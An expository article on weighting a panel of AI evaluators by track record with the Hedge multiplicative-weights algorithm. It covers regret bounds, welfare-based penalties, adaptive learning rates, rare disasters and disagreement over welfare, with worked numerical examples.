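# Scoring AI evaluators by their track record with multiplicative weights

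## The problem of whom to trust, and the Hedge algorithm

An AI evaluator is an AI system that grades options, outputs or plans before someone acts on them. Researchers also call such systems judges or graders, and most current ones are large language models that score an answer or pick the better of two. Organisations often run several evaluators on the same material, and when the evaluators disagree, someone must decide how much each one counts. Multiplicative weights algorithms base this decision on track record. They give every evaluator a positive weight and, after each outcome, multiply that weight by a factor that is smaller the worse the evaluator did. The best-known of these algorithms is Hedge.

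Suppose a research funder sends every proposal to ten AI evaluators, each of which recommends funding or refusal. On one proposal, six recommend funding and four refusal. The funder has no history with any of them. Some may be excellent, some may reward confident prose, and several may be near-copies of one underlying model. Suppose also that the funder later learns whether the money would have been well spent, even for proposals it refused. This is a generous assumption, but it isolates the question of trust. How should the funder combine the ten recommendations over 1,000 such proposals without knowing at the start which evaluators are reliable?

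Panels of language-model judges exist mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. These judges can grade far more material than humans can, according to *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026). But a single judge may have systematic biases, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends drawing a panel from different model families and taking the majority verdict. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, observes that most panels take a majority vote or average the scores, although reliability varies sharply from judge to judge. For example, the judge that best assesses coherence can be among the worst at assessing relevance.

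Majority voting is popular, but it is unclear how much it helps. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, nine language-model judgements of the same yes-or-no criterion were unanimous in about 86% of nearly 40,000 cases. Taking the majority of the nine raised agreement with each of two human reviewers by only about one percentage point over a single judgement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes on three tests of language inference, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. If the best member alone does as well as the vote, it would be valuable to know which member that is, but nobody knows beforehand.

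### Prediction with expert advice

Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice. The "experts" can be anything that issues recommendations, and in the funder's case they are the evaluators. In each round, the evaluators make their recommendations, the decision-maker sees them and commits to a decision, and then the outcome becomes known. Each evaluator and the decision-maker then receive a penalty, which in the simplest version is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Computing the penalty requires a reference verdict, which is whatever the decision-maker treats as the right answer, such as a measured outcome or a human label.

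Classical forecasting theory assumes that outcomes come from a stable random process, so past frequencies are a guide to future ones. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), the standard textbook on the subject, drops that assumption and allows outcomes to come from any mechanism, including an opponent who reacts to the decision-maker's behaviour. This matters for AI evaluators because the people who write proposals may learn what the evaluators like and adapt.

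Without a random process there is no expected error to minimise, and if the outcomes are unfavourable enough, everyone does badly. The theory therefore uses a relative standard called regret, which is the decision-maker's total penalty minus that of the single evaluator that did best in hindsight. The aim is a rule whose regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, whatever the outcomes, so that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

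A plain majority vote fails this standard. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) gives the example of forecasters who predict each morning whether a stock will rise, where the majority may be wrong every day. In the funder's case, six near-copies with the same blind spot would outvote four good evaluators on the first proposal and still on the thousandth, because every evaluator's vote keeps the same weight regardless of its record.

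### From halving to Weighted Majority

Suppose first that one of the ten evaluators never errs, but the funder does not know which. The funder can follow the majority of the evaluators that have not yet erred. Whenever that majority is wrong, the funder drops everyone in it, which removes at least half of the remaining evaluators. Ten become at most five, then at most two, then one, so after three mistakes only the perfect evaluator is left. With N evaluators, the majority makes at most log₂ N mistakes. This method is called the halving algorithm, and it sets an evaluator's weight to zero when that evaluator errs (w ← 0).

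The trouble is the word "never". One wrongly recorded outcome is enough to expel the best evaluator for good, and once each of the ten has erred there is nobody left to follow. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, replaced expulsion by a discount. Every evaluator starts with weight 1, and the group takes whichever decision has the larger total weight behind it. An evaluator that errs then has its weight reduced:

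w ← β·w, with β a fixed number between 0 and 1.

Setting β = 0 gives the halving algorithm. With any larger β, a single error does not eliminate an evaluator, and one whose accuracy improves can regain influence as others make mistakes. The original version changes the weights only after the group's decision was wrong, but Littlestone and Warmuth's mistake bounds hold equally if the weights change after every round.

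Their proof is short, and the same idea carries over to Hedge. Let W be the sum of all weights, which starts at N. When the group errs, the evaluators on the wrong side held at least half of W, and their weights shrink by the factor β. W therefore falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of its former size. After m mistakes by the group, W is at most N·((1 + β)/2)^m. Meanwhile an evaluator with m* mistakes still has weight at least β^m*, and one weight cannot exceed the sum of all of them. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

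m ≤ (ln N + m*·ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

With ten evaluators and β = 1/2, if the best evaluator makes 100 mistakes, the group makes at most 248. Moving β closer to 1 lowers the multiple of m* towards 2, but never below it, and makes the ln N term larger.

Changing how the weights are calculated cannot remove that factor of 2, because anyone can still compute the result of the vote in advance. *Online Learning*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon, shows why with an example of two evaluators, one that always recommends funding and one that always recommends refusal. If every outcome goes against the group's decision, the group is wrong all T times. Exactly one evaluator is wrong each time, because the two always disagree, so the better one is wrong at most T/2 times. The regret is therefore at least T/2, however the group sets its weights.

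Randomising solves this. The decision-maker draws one evaluator at random and follows it, instead of always following the side with more weight. Each evaluator's chance of being drawn is its share, which is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An opponent who must fix the outcome before the draw can no longer be sure of causing a mistake. If the shares are split evenly between the two sides, the chance of a mistake is one half. Littlestone and Warmuth also analysed a randomised version, and showed that its expected long-run rate of mistakes can be made arbitrarily close to the best evaluator's.

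### Hedge

Weighted Majority treats every error as the same size, but an evaluator that gave a failed project a 55% chance of success was less wrong than one that gave it 95%. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) extends the method to penalties of any size between 0 and 1. It introduces the method with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let friends place the bets. The gambler stakes the same sum on every race and divides it among the friends according to how well they have done so far, hoping to win almost as much over the season as the luckiest friend would have won with all the money.

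Hedge runs as follows.

1. Give each of the N evaluators the weight 1.
2. Before each decision, compute the shares: pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_N).
3. Follow evaluator i with probability pᵢ.
4. Once the outcome is known, charge each evaluator its penalty and update every weight: w ← w·exp(−η·penalty).

The constant η is the learning rate. Freund and Schapire wrote the factor as β raised to the power of the penalty, which is equivalent, with β = exp(−η). The exponential form is now the usual one, and current research still builds on it unchanged. For example, *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) applies the rule to a setting where weights must stay fixed within a batch of decisions, and updates them afterward using each evaluator's total penalty for the batch.

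For penalties of exactly 0 or 1, Hedge is the same algorithm as the randomised Weighted Majority rule, but Hedge also allows penalties in between. At η = 0.136, a value shown later to suit the funder, a penalty of 1 multiplies an evaluator's weight by 0.873, a penalty of one half multiplies it by 0.934, and no penalty leaves it unchanged. Since the factors multiply, the weight at any time is exp(−η × total penalty so far), so an error in the first week lowers it by the same factor as an equally penalised error yesterday.

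The group's penalty in a round is the share-weighted average of the evaluators' penalties, Σ pᵢ·ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the penalty of evaluator i. This is the decision-maker's expected penalty from the random draw. If the evaluators give numerical grades, the funder can skip the draw and use the share-weighted average of the grades as the group's grade. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the same guarantee for this procedure when the penalty is convex in the grade, meaning that the penalty for an averaged grade never exceeds the average of the separate penalties. Squared error has this property. Choosing one of many options by graded welfare (how good the outcome was for those it affected) requires a more careful definition of the penalty, but the update stays the same.

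Equal starting weights suit a funder that doesn't know which evaluator is better, but a funder with reasons to prefer one may give it a higher starting weight. Freund and Schapire treat the starting weights as a kind of prior. Unequal weights make the guarantee tighter relative to the evaluators that start with more weight and looser relative to the rest.

### The regret bound

The proof that Hedge has low regret again tracks W, the sum of the weights. *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 8* (Koolen, 2026) gives a version that yields the sharp constant.

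After T decisions, the best evaluator has total penalty L* and weight exp(−η·L*). The other weights are positive, so W is at least exp(−η·L*).

Next, how large W can be. In a single round, each weight shrinks by its own factor exp(−η·ℓᵢ), so W as a whole shrinks by the share-weighted average of these factors. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about quantities that stay within a fixed interval, puts a cap on such an average. For penalties between 0 and 1 it reads

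Σ pᵢ·exp(−η·ℓᵢ) ≤ exp(−η·g + η²/8),

where g is the group's penalty in that round. The term η²/8 pays for the spread of the penalties around their average. W starts at N, and multiplying the caps for all T rounds shows that it ends no higher than N·exp(−η·G + η²·T/8), where G is the group's total penalty.

The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one. Taking logarithms of both, dividing by η and rearranging gives

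G − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + η·T/8.

The left side is the regret. On the right, the first term is large when η is small, because a cautious rule takes a long time to move weight away from bad evaluators. The second is large when η is large, because a jumpy rule overreacts to single outcomes. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at η = √(8·ln N/T), and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √((T/2)·ln N).

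For the funder, with N = 10 evaluators and T = 1,000 proposals, this gives η of about 0.136 and a regret of at most about 34, or 0.034 per proposal. With 100 evaluators, the limit would rise only to 48, because it depends on N only through its logarithm. With 10 evaluators and 10,000 proposals, the limit would be 107, but the average per proposal would fall to about 0.011.

Choosing the right η depends on knowing T in advance, which a funder may not. A wrong guess does modest damage, since an η twice or half the right size raises the limit on regret from 34 to about 42. Koolen also points to the "doubling trick", in which the decision-maker tunes η for a short horizon and, each time the horizon runs out, starts again with a horizon twice as long. Each restart resets the weights, which is harmless for the limit on regret but awkward for anyone who wants to read the weights as a long-term record.

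No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Koolen constructs an adversary that forces regret of the order √(T·ln N) on any algorithm, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the constant in the bound cannot be improved in general. Better guarantees are possible in easier cases. For example, if the funder knows beforehand that the best evaluator's total penalty will not exceed 50 and tunes η to that figure, Freund and Schapire's original analysis limits the regret to about 17.5.

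### How much the bound guarantees

The bound guarantees that, over the whole run, the group does nearly as well as its best member, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Arora and colleagues stress that the evaluators may be correlated in any way and may know nothing about the subject, and that the outcomes may even depend on the current weights. The six near-copies that would have controlled a majority vote indefinitely do no lasting harm, because their weights all shrink whenever they err together. If the decision-maker draws evaluators at random, the guarantee applies to the expected total, and the actual total will vary around it.

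Even the best evaluator may be bad. If the best of the ten evaluators collects a total penalty of 600 over 1,000 proposals, Hedge keeps the group's total at or below about 634, which would be useless to a funder. Such shared failure is realistic. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four language-model judges with clinicians on the same 50 answers by medical AI systems. All four judges credited the systems with an appropriate response more often than the stricter of two independent clinicians did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. If that clinician was right, shifting weight among the four judges can favor the least lenient one, but no choice of weights will make the panel strict enough.

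The weights are also not probabilities of being right, because an evaluator's share of the total weight depends only on the learning rate and the differences in total penalty. Suppose the best evaluator has a total penalty of 100 after 1,000 proposals and the other nine have 120 each. At η = 0.136, the best one holds about 63% of the total weight. It would hold the same share if the totals were 700 and 720, even though it would then be wrong seven times in ten. (On yes-or-no questions, the funder would do much better by reversing that evaluator's advice, but Hedge can't do this unless someone adds the reversed evaluator to the group.) Doubling η raises the share to 96% with no new evidence about the evaluators.

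Koolen notes that the same kind of update generalises Bayes' rule, and in one setting an evaluator's share is a Bayesian probability. In that setting, each evaluator states a probability for every possible outcome, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and η equals 1. If we assume that one evaluator's forecasts describe the true process, each evaluator's share is the probability that its forecasts are the ones that do. This penalty has no upper limit, so an evaluator that gave the actual outcome zero probability loses all its weight at once. Hedge's shares are not probabilities in this sense, because Hedge keeps penalties between 0 and 1 and sets η from the number of decisions.

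## Penalties for decisions with many options and graded welfare

So far the funder has only had to say yes or no. Now suppose three projects compete for one grant: a battery, a vaccine and a new variety of seed. The evaluators may disagree about which project is best and by how much, and the outcomes also differ by degree. If the funder only counted mistakes, an evaluator that preferred the second-best project would get the same penalty as one that preferred the worst.

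A graded penalty combines each evaluator's support with the welfare of the options. Evaluator i divides one unit of support among the K options, and qᵢ(a) is the part that goes to option a. W(a) is the welfare of option a, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is

ℓᵢ = 1 − Σ qᵢ(a)·W(a),

where the sum runs over all options. This sum is the welfare the funder could have expected from picking an option at random, with evaluator i's support as the probabilities. An evaluator that puts all its support on an option with welfare 1 receives no penalty.

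The formula needs the welfare of every option, including those the funder turned down. The funder might have this information, called full feedback, if other funders pay for the rejected projects. If only the chosen project's outcome becomes known, the funder has to estimate the rest, which changes the algorithm. Full feedback is easier to get when the options are pieces of software. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025), for example, selects among small "draft" language models that speed up a larger one. Hedge and its variants, which use the losses of all the candidates, did better there than methods designed for partial feedback.

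### The regret bound still holds

Hedge needs no change, because the proof of its regret bound assumes only that penalties lie between 0 and 1 and that the group's penalty is the share-weighted average of the evaluators' penalties. The general framework of Arora and colleagues likewise assumes only that penalties stay within a fixed range. In that framework, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of n alternatives and then learns the penalty for each. The alternatives correspond to the evaluators here, not to the projects.

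The welfare-based penalty meets both conditions. Each evaluator's support adds up to 1, so Σ qᵢ(a)·W(a) is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, and the penalty also lies between 0 and 1. For the group, suppose the funder draws an evaluator according to the shares pᵢ and then draws a project according to that evaluator's support. Project a wins the grant with probability Q(a) = Σ pᵢ·qᵢ(a), which we call the blended support. The funder's expected penalty is 1 − Σ Q(a)·W(a), which equals Σ pᵢ·ℓᵢ after rearranging the sums.

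The group's expected total welfare over T grants is therefore at most √((T/2)·ln N) below the best evaluator's. With ten evaluators and 1,000 grants, this bound is again about 34, where one unit is the difference between the worst and best possible outcomes of a single grant. The bound does not depend on the number of projects, and the list of projects can change completely from one grant to the next.

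The funder still needs the random draw, because always choosing the project with the most blended support would be as predictable as a weighted majority vote. A funder that can split the grant can instead give each project the fraction Q(a) of the money. If welfare grows in proportion to the money, this yields the same welfare as the draw does on average, without randomness.

### One grant with three evaluators

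Suppose the battery turns out to have a welfare of 0.2, the vaccine 0.9 and the seed 0.5. Three evaluators, A, B and C, start with equal weights, and the learning rate is η = 0.5.

| Evaluator | Support for battery | Support for vaccine | Support for seed | Penalty | Weight after the round | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.730 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.900 | 0.37 |
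| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.811 | 0.33 |

For A, the expected welfare is 0.7·0.2 + 0.2·0.9 + 0.1·0.5 = 0.37, so the penalty is 0.63 and the weight becomes exp(−0.5·0.63) = 0.730. The three weights add up to 2.441, and dividing each by this total gives the new shares.

One round at this learning rate changes the blended support and expected welfare only slightly. Before the round, the support was 0.27 for the battery, 0.40 for the vaccine and 0.33 for the seed. With the new shares, it is 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. If the same three projects came up again, the expected welfare would be 0.59, up from 0.58.

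If the funder had instead given a penalty of 1 to every evaluator whose favourite was not the best project, A and C would each have ended with a share of 0.27 and B with 0.45. Under the graded penalty, C ends with a larger share than A because the seed project did some good.

B favoured the right project and still received a penalty of 0.21. Of this, 0.10 was unavoidable because even the vaccine had a welfare below 1. The other 0.11 came from the support B gave to the battery and the seed. Because the penalty is linear in support, an evaluator minimises its expected penalty by putting all its support on the option with the highest expected welfare, even if it is only slightly confident in that option. An evaluator that instead reports its honest probability that each project is best will score worse than an equally informed one that names a single project.

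### Subtracting a common amount

Including the 0.10 shortfall that nobody could have avoided in every evaluator's penalty does not change the shares. If the funder subtracts an amount c from every penalty in a round, every weight is multiplied by exp(η·c), and this factor cancels when the funder divides by the total weight. Without the shortfall, the penalties of A, B and C are 0.53, 0.11 and 0.32, the weights become 0.767, 0.946 and 0.852, and the shares are again 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. Regret also stays the same, because the group's total penalty and the best evaluator's total penalty fall by the same amount.

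The reduced penalty is Σ qᵢ(a)·(W* − W(a)), where W* is the welfare of the best option. This is the welfare that the evaluator's support gave up compared with the best option. It is often the better number to publish because it penalizes an evaluator for bad advice, not for bad options. If a recession lowers the welfare of all three projects by 0.1, the original penalties all rise by 0.1, but the reduced penalties and the shares don't change.

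The cancellation works only if every evaluator takes part in every round. An evaluator that skipped a round in which all the projects were poor would avoid a large penalty that the others received. Penalizing only the welfare given up reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because a skipped round then counts as a perfect one.

### Exponential and linear updates

Arora and colleagues use a linear factor in their main algorithm, w ← w·(1 − η·penalty), and treat the exponential factor of Hedge as a variant. The two are close when η·penalty is small. C's weight, for instance, would be 0.790 after the linear update instead of 0.811. Unlike the exponential update, though, the linear one is sensitive to common shifts:

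| Update at η = 0.5 | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, original penalties | 0.299 | 0.369 | 0.332 |
| Exponential, 0.10 subtracted | 0.299 | 0.369 | 0.332 |
| Linear, original penalties | 0.289 | 0.378 | 0.333 |
| Linear, 0.10 subtracted | 0.292 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

(C keeps exactly a third under the linear update because its penalty happens to equal the group's.)

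The linear update and Hedge have similar guarantees. For penalties between 0 and 1, the linear update's regret is at most η·L* + (ln N)/η, where L* is the best evaluator's total penalty. If the funder has ten evaluators and knows that L* will not exceed 50, the best η is about 0.21 and the regret is at most about 21.5, compared with 17.5 for Hedge. Arora and colleagues prefer the linear update for some applications because, in their bound for Hedge, the term multiplied by η depends on the whole group's penalties and not just the best evaluator's.

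The exponential update has a clear advantage for keeping a track record because the weight depends only on the total penalty. If one evaluator has penalties of 1 and 0 and another has 0.5 and 0.5, the exponential update with η = 0.5 gives both a weight of 0.607. The linear update gives the uneven evaluator 0.500 and the steady one 0.563, although their advice was worth the same in total welfare. A funder that uses the linear update therefore rewards steadiness, perhaps without meaning to.

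### Adaptive learning rates

The fixed learning rate used so far prepares for the worst case. The proof behind it allows the group's penalty g to exceed the quantity

m = −(1/η)·ln Σ pᵢ·exp(−η·ℓᵢ)

by up to η/8 in any round. This difference, which de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, call the mixability gap, is zero when all evaluators receive the same penalty and grows as their penalties spread out. In the round with A, B and C it was 0.0073, while the worst-case allowance was 0.0625. The fixed rate was much more cautious than this round required.

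The AdaHedge algorithm, from the same paper, tunes the rate to the gaps that actually occur by setting η = (ln N)/Δ, where Δ is the sum of all gaps so far. At the start Δ is zero and η is infinite, so all the weight goes to the evaluators with the lowest total penalty. The rate falls as the gaps add up. If A, B and C had begun under AdaHedge, the first gap would have been 0.42 − 0.21 = 0.21 and the next learning rate ln 3/0.21, or about 5.2. Their shares after the single grant would have been 0.08, 0.69 and 0.23.

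This is a lot to conclude from one grant, but it helps when one evaluator really is better. *Adaptive Hedge*, by van Erven, Koolen and colleagues, analyzes an earlier version of the algorithm. It assumes that penalties are independent from round to round and that one evaluator's expected penalty is lower than all the others' by at least a fixed margin. It proves that the regret then stays, with high probability, below a constant that does not depend on the number of decisions, T. Versions of Hedge tuned for the worst case typically have regret of order √T even on such easy data. However, AdaHedge has a weaker guarantee when the data are hard. For ten evaluators and 1,000 decisions, the AdaHedge bound of de Rooij and colleagues is about 62 in the worst case, against 34 for Hedge with the right fixed rate.

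Because AdaHedge varies the rate, the funder has to store each evaluator's total penalty and recompute all the weights at the current rate, instead of multiplying yesterday's weights by today's factors. As the rate falls, the shares drift back towards equality even if the totals stay equally far apart. In the earlier example with total penalties of 100 and 120, halving η would cut the best evaluator's share from 63% to 30%. A falling share therefore doesn't by itself show that an evaluator has got worse, and the total penalties are the better long-term record.

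### Evaluators that report grades

Most AI evaluators grade each option instead of dividing support among the options. The funder could penalize each evaluator by the average squared error between its grades and the welfare that followed, but an evaluator with more accurate grades can still give worse advice. Suppose evaluator D grades the battery, the vaccine and the seed 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and evaluator E grades them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. If the true values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, D's average squared error is 0.063 and E's is 0.043. E is more accurate, but it grades the seed highest, which has a welfare of 0.5, while D grades the vaccine highest, which has a welfare of 0.9.

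*Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes a general way to score a forecast by the decision it leads to. The forecaster reports a belief about what will happen, the scorer works out the best decision for someone who holds that belief, and the forecaster receives the payoff of that decision. An honest report is then always at least as good as any other. Applied to grades, the method places all of an evaluator's support on its top-graded option, so D's penalty is 0.1 and E's is 0.5. Because the method considers only which option has the highest grade, D would have received the same penalty for grading the three projects perfectly.

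If the funder converts grades to support in this way, it must blend the support, not the grades. Suppose one evaluator grades three options 1, 0 and 0.6, and another grades them 0, 1 and 0.6. The average grades are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the third option wins although neither evaluator recommended it. If the welfare values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, each evaluator's penalty is 0.1 and the group's is 1. Hedge's guarantee does not cover a group that decides this way. Averaging grades is safe with squared error because that penalty is convex, but the welfare of the top-graded option can jump when a grade changes slightly.

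No published proposal appears to combine Hedge with realised welfare to score AI evaluators, so the rule described here combines standard parts. The closest published rule is a payment rule in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), which considers advisers, possibly AI systems, that recommend actions to a principal. The adviser receives v(a, y), the value to the principal of the recommended action a given the externally established state y, whether or not the principal followed the recommendation. For an evaluator that puts all its support on one option, this equals 1 minus the welfare-based penalty. The paper shows that honest advice is a best response if the adviser has no other stake in the decision and cannot influence the outcome used to score it. The rule pays for each recommendation separately and keeps no running weights.

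Other proposals include parts of this approach. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) keeps running weights for human workers who forecast how likely one answer is to be preferred to another, and lowers each worker's weight according to the squared error of the forecast. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) comes closer to welfare by suggesting that a stress-test score for safety judges be calibrated against the losses from their wrong verdicts or the regret of the decisions that follow. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) uses realised welfare to test whether a decision-maker or a rival adviser is better informed when only the chosen option's outcome is visible. A suitable score can identify which is better informed if both choose at the same time. With two options, however, no such score can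 also guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, because a decision-maker who only wants to win the comparison will make poor decisions to do so.

### Rare disasters

To put welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, the funder must specify the worst possible outcome. Suppose most grants lead to welfare between 0 and 1, but a project could, very rarely, release a dangerous pathogen, which would count as −99. The range is then 100, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 compresses all ordinary outcomes into the space between 0.99 and 1.

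This rescaling nearly stops the weights from changing. For two evaluators and 1,000 grants, the usual learning rate is 0.0745. If one evaluator's advice is worth 0.1 more per grant on the ordinary scale and no disaster occurs, that evaluator ends with more than 99.9% of the weight without rescaling. Rescaling cuts its total advantage from 100 to 1, so it ends with 52%.

*Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states the regret bound of Hedge for any range B. With equal starting weights, the regret relative to any single evaluator is at most (ln N)/η + η·B²·T/8. The best learning rate is B times smaller than with a range of 1, and it gives a bound of B·√((T/2)·ln N). Keeping the same bound on average regret per grant therefore requires the number of grants to grow with the square of the range. The funder with ten evaluators needed 1,000 grants to limit average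 regret to 0.034 per grant, and with a range of 100 it would need ten million. Arora and colleagues run into the same problem in linear programming, where they call the range the "width". Their limit on the number of rounds needed to learn a linear classifier with multiplicative weights also grows with the square of the width.

The rescaling only partly explains the slow learning. One disaster loses as much welfare as an advantage of 0.1 per grant gains over about 1,000 grants. If a disaster threatens only one grant in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 grants contain none. We can then tell from the record which evaluator is better at ordinary grants but not which one would have backed the pathogen, and the latter may matter more.

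Cutting off the scale, for example by counting every outcome below 0 as 0, restores the speed of learning but can reverse the ranking of evaluators. Suppose one evaluator's advice yields 0.6 on ordinary grants but leads to a disaster once in 200 grants, while another's always yields 0.5. The true averages are about 0.10 and 0.50. After the cut they are about 0.60 and 0.50, so Hedge would move its weight to the first evaluator.

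Adaptive rates help with a different problem, which is that the range may not be known beforehand. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which combines macroeconomic forecasts, uses AdaHedge because the best constant rate depends on the largest spread of losses that will occur. De Rooij and colleagues prove that AdaHedge's shares stay the same if all penalties are multiplied by a constant or if a common amount is added in any round, so measuring welfare from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 has no effect. Their bound also uses a narrower range than that of welfare. This range is the largest difference between two evaluators' penalties in a single round, so a disastrous option that no evaluator supported does not widen it.

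AdaHedge therefore learns quickly until the evaluators first disagree about a disastrous option. But until then it learns only from ordinary grants, and by the time the evaluators disagree, it may have given nearly all the weight to the wrong one.

### When people disagree about welfare

Giving each option a single number W(a) requires choosing how to weigh one person's benefit against another's, even if the choice is to weigh everyone equally. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, define welfare as an average of individual utilities, each multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. They show that ordinary accuracy is a welfare function of this kind, in which all people count equally and each person's utility depends only on whether the prediction about them was correct. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) applies both equal and adaptive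 weights to the same estimates of each stakeholder's satisfaction to measure how much variance the weights add to the combined score. Those estimates come from AI judges, which are a further source of error.

The weight given to each group's welfare can change which evaluator looks best. Suppose the welfare values in the example are averages over two groups. For patients, the battery, the vaccine and the seed are worth 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2. For farmers, they are worth 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. B has a lower penalty than C by the patients' values (0.17 versus 0.64), but a higher one by the farmers' values (0.25 versus 0.20).

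*Prediction with expert evaluators’ advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) studies evaluators that forecast the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, where each evaluator judges both itself and the group by its own loss function. Their total losses are on different scales, so there is no single best evaluator for the group to compete with. Chernov and Vovk prove that the group can still do almost as well as every evaluator at once, by each evaluator's own standard. Under evaluator n's loss function, the group's total loss exceeds the evaluator's by at most (ln N)/ηₙ, where ηₙ is a constant that depends on the loss function. This limit does not grow with the number of forecasts.

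The method is called defensive forecasting. For each evaluator, the group tracks exp(ηₙ·(group's loss − evaluator's loss)), with both losses measured by that evaluator's loss function. The average of these terms starts at 1. Before each outcome, the group chooses a forecast that keeps the average from rising, whether the outcome is yes or no. Because the average of the N terms stays at or below 1, each term stays at or below N, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

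Such a forecast always exists if the loss functions are proper, meaning that stating the true probability minimises the expected loss, and mixable, a curvature condition that squared error and logarithmic loss satisfy. For such losses, the average would not rise in expectation if the outcome were random with the probability that the group states. A continuity argument then shows that some forecast keeps the average from rising under either outcome.

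With ten evaluators, the group can keep its regret below 3.0 in logarithmic loss and below 1.5 in squared error at the same time. These limits are only about 30% higher than the limits for meeting one standard alone, which are 2.3 and 1.15. The method also handles evaluators that skip rounds, since it can compare the group with each evaluator on only the questions that evaluator answered.

This does not resolve the dispute between the patients and the farmers. Proper loss functions may differ in how heavily they penalise a given error, but the true probability is the best forecast under all of them. People who disagree about welfare may want different projects even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose that in every round one group assigns welfare 1 to the first of two options and 0 to the second, and the other group does the opposite. Each group has an evaluator that always supports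 that group's favourite and so has no penalty by its values. Whatever the funder does, its penalties by the two standards add up to 1 in each round, so after T rounds its regret is at least T/2 by one of them. The welfare-based penalty is neither proper nor mixable, so the theorem of Chernov and Vovk does not apply to it.

Their method is still useful for the factual part of the problem, such as the probability that a vaccine will pass its trial. The funder has to settle the weights of the two groups in some other way, but it can check how much they affect which evaluator to trust. With full feedback, it can keep a separate set of evaluator weights for each definition of welfare, all based on the same grants. In the example, B has a lower penalty than C unless the farmers count for more than 90% of the total, so most people who disagree about the grant could still agree on the evaluator.

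## Whether a higher score means a more correct evaluator

After running Hedge for a year, a funder can rank the evaluators by weight. Whether that ranking matches how often they are right depends on what the weights measure and on how much of the difference between two evaluators is luck. Both problems arise even with full feedback, so assume again that the funder learns the welfare of every option.

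If the evaluators start with equal weights and the learning rate is fixed, their weights depend only on their total penalties, so the evaluator whose advice has lost the least welfare so far has the largest weight. An evaluator's accuracy affects its weight only by changing decisions.

### Accuracy that changes no decision

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a rain forecaster whose probabilities are wrong but harmless. The same example works for grants. Suppose evaluator F gives half of the projects a 40% chance of success and the other half 60%, but 20% of the first half succeed and 80% of the second. Evaluator G correctly states 20% and 80%. G's average squared error is 0.16 and F's is 0.20.

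Now suppose the funder backs every project with at least an even chance, and welfare is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. F and G then recommend the same projects every time. Both have an average penalty of 0.20, and their weights stay equal however many projects they judge.

A very small error can also make every decision wrong. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) considers a forecaster that gives a 50.01% chance of rain on dry days and 49.99% on wet ones. Anyone who takes an umbrella when rain seems more likely than not will be wrong every day. The forecaster's squared error is 0.2501, barely worse than the 0.25 of one that always says 50%. But if half the days are wet, someone who relies on the constant forecast will be right half the time.

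Some mistakes are also worse than others. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, gives the example of a menu with three offers worth 100, 99 and 0 to the buyer. One AI buyer picks the best offer 90% of the time and otherwise the worthless one, and earns 90 on average. Another picks the best offer 80% of the time and otherwise the one worth 99, and earns 99.8. The average loss is the error rate times the average loss per error, which is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the first buyer and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the second. Scaled to between 0 and 1, these losses become penalties of 0.1 and 0.002. After 1,000 decisions at the usual learning rate for two evaluators, the less accurate buyer would hold about 99.9% of the weight.

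### How a decision induces a scoring rule

F and G tie only because the funder's threshold is one half. Suppose instead that refusing a project frees money worth a guaranteed 0.3, while funding it yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The funder should then back any project with at least a 30% chance of success. F's forecast of 40% leads the funder to back the weaker half of the projects, which yields 0.2 on average instead of the 0.3 from refusing them. F's average penalty is now 0.50 and G's is 0.45, so G scores better.

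Every decision problem thus induces its own proper score, by the method described earlier for evaluators that report grades. In the notation of Hartline and colleagues, the score is

S(p, θ) = U(a*(p), θ),

where U(a, θ) is the payoff of action a if the outcome is θ, and a*(p) is the best action for someone who believes the forecast p. The converse also holds. Take any proper score between 0 and 1, treat the choice of a number to report as the action, and let the score be the payoff. The best action is then to report honestly, so this decision problem induces the score we started with. To choose a proper scoring rule is therefore to choose a decision problem, even if the funder never thinks of it that way.

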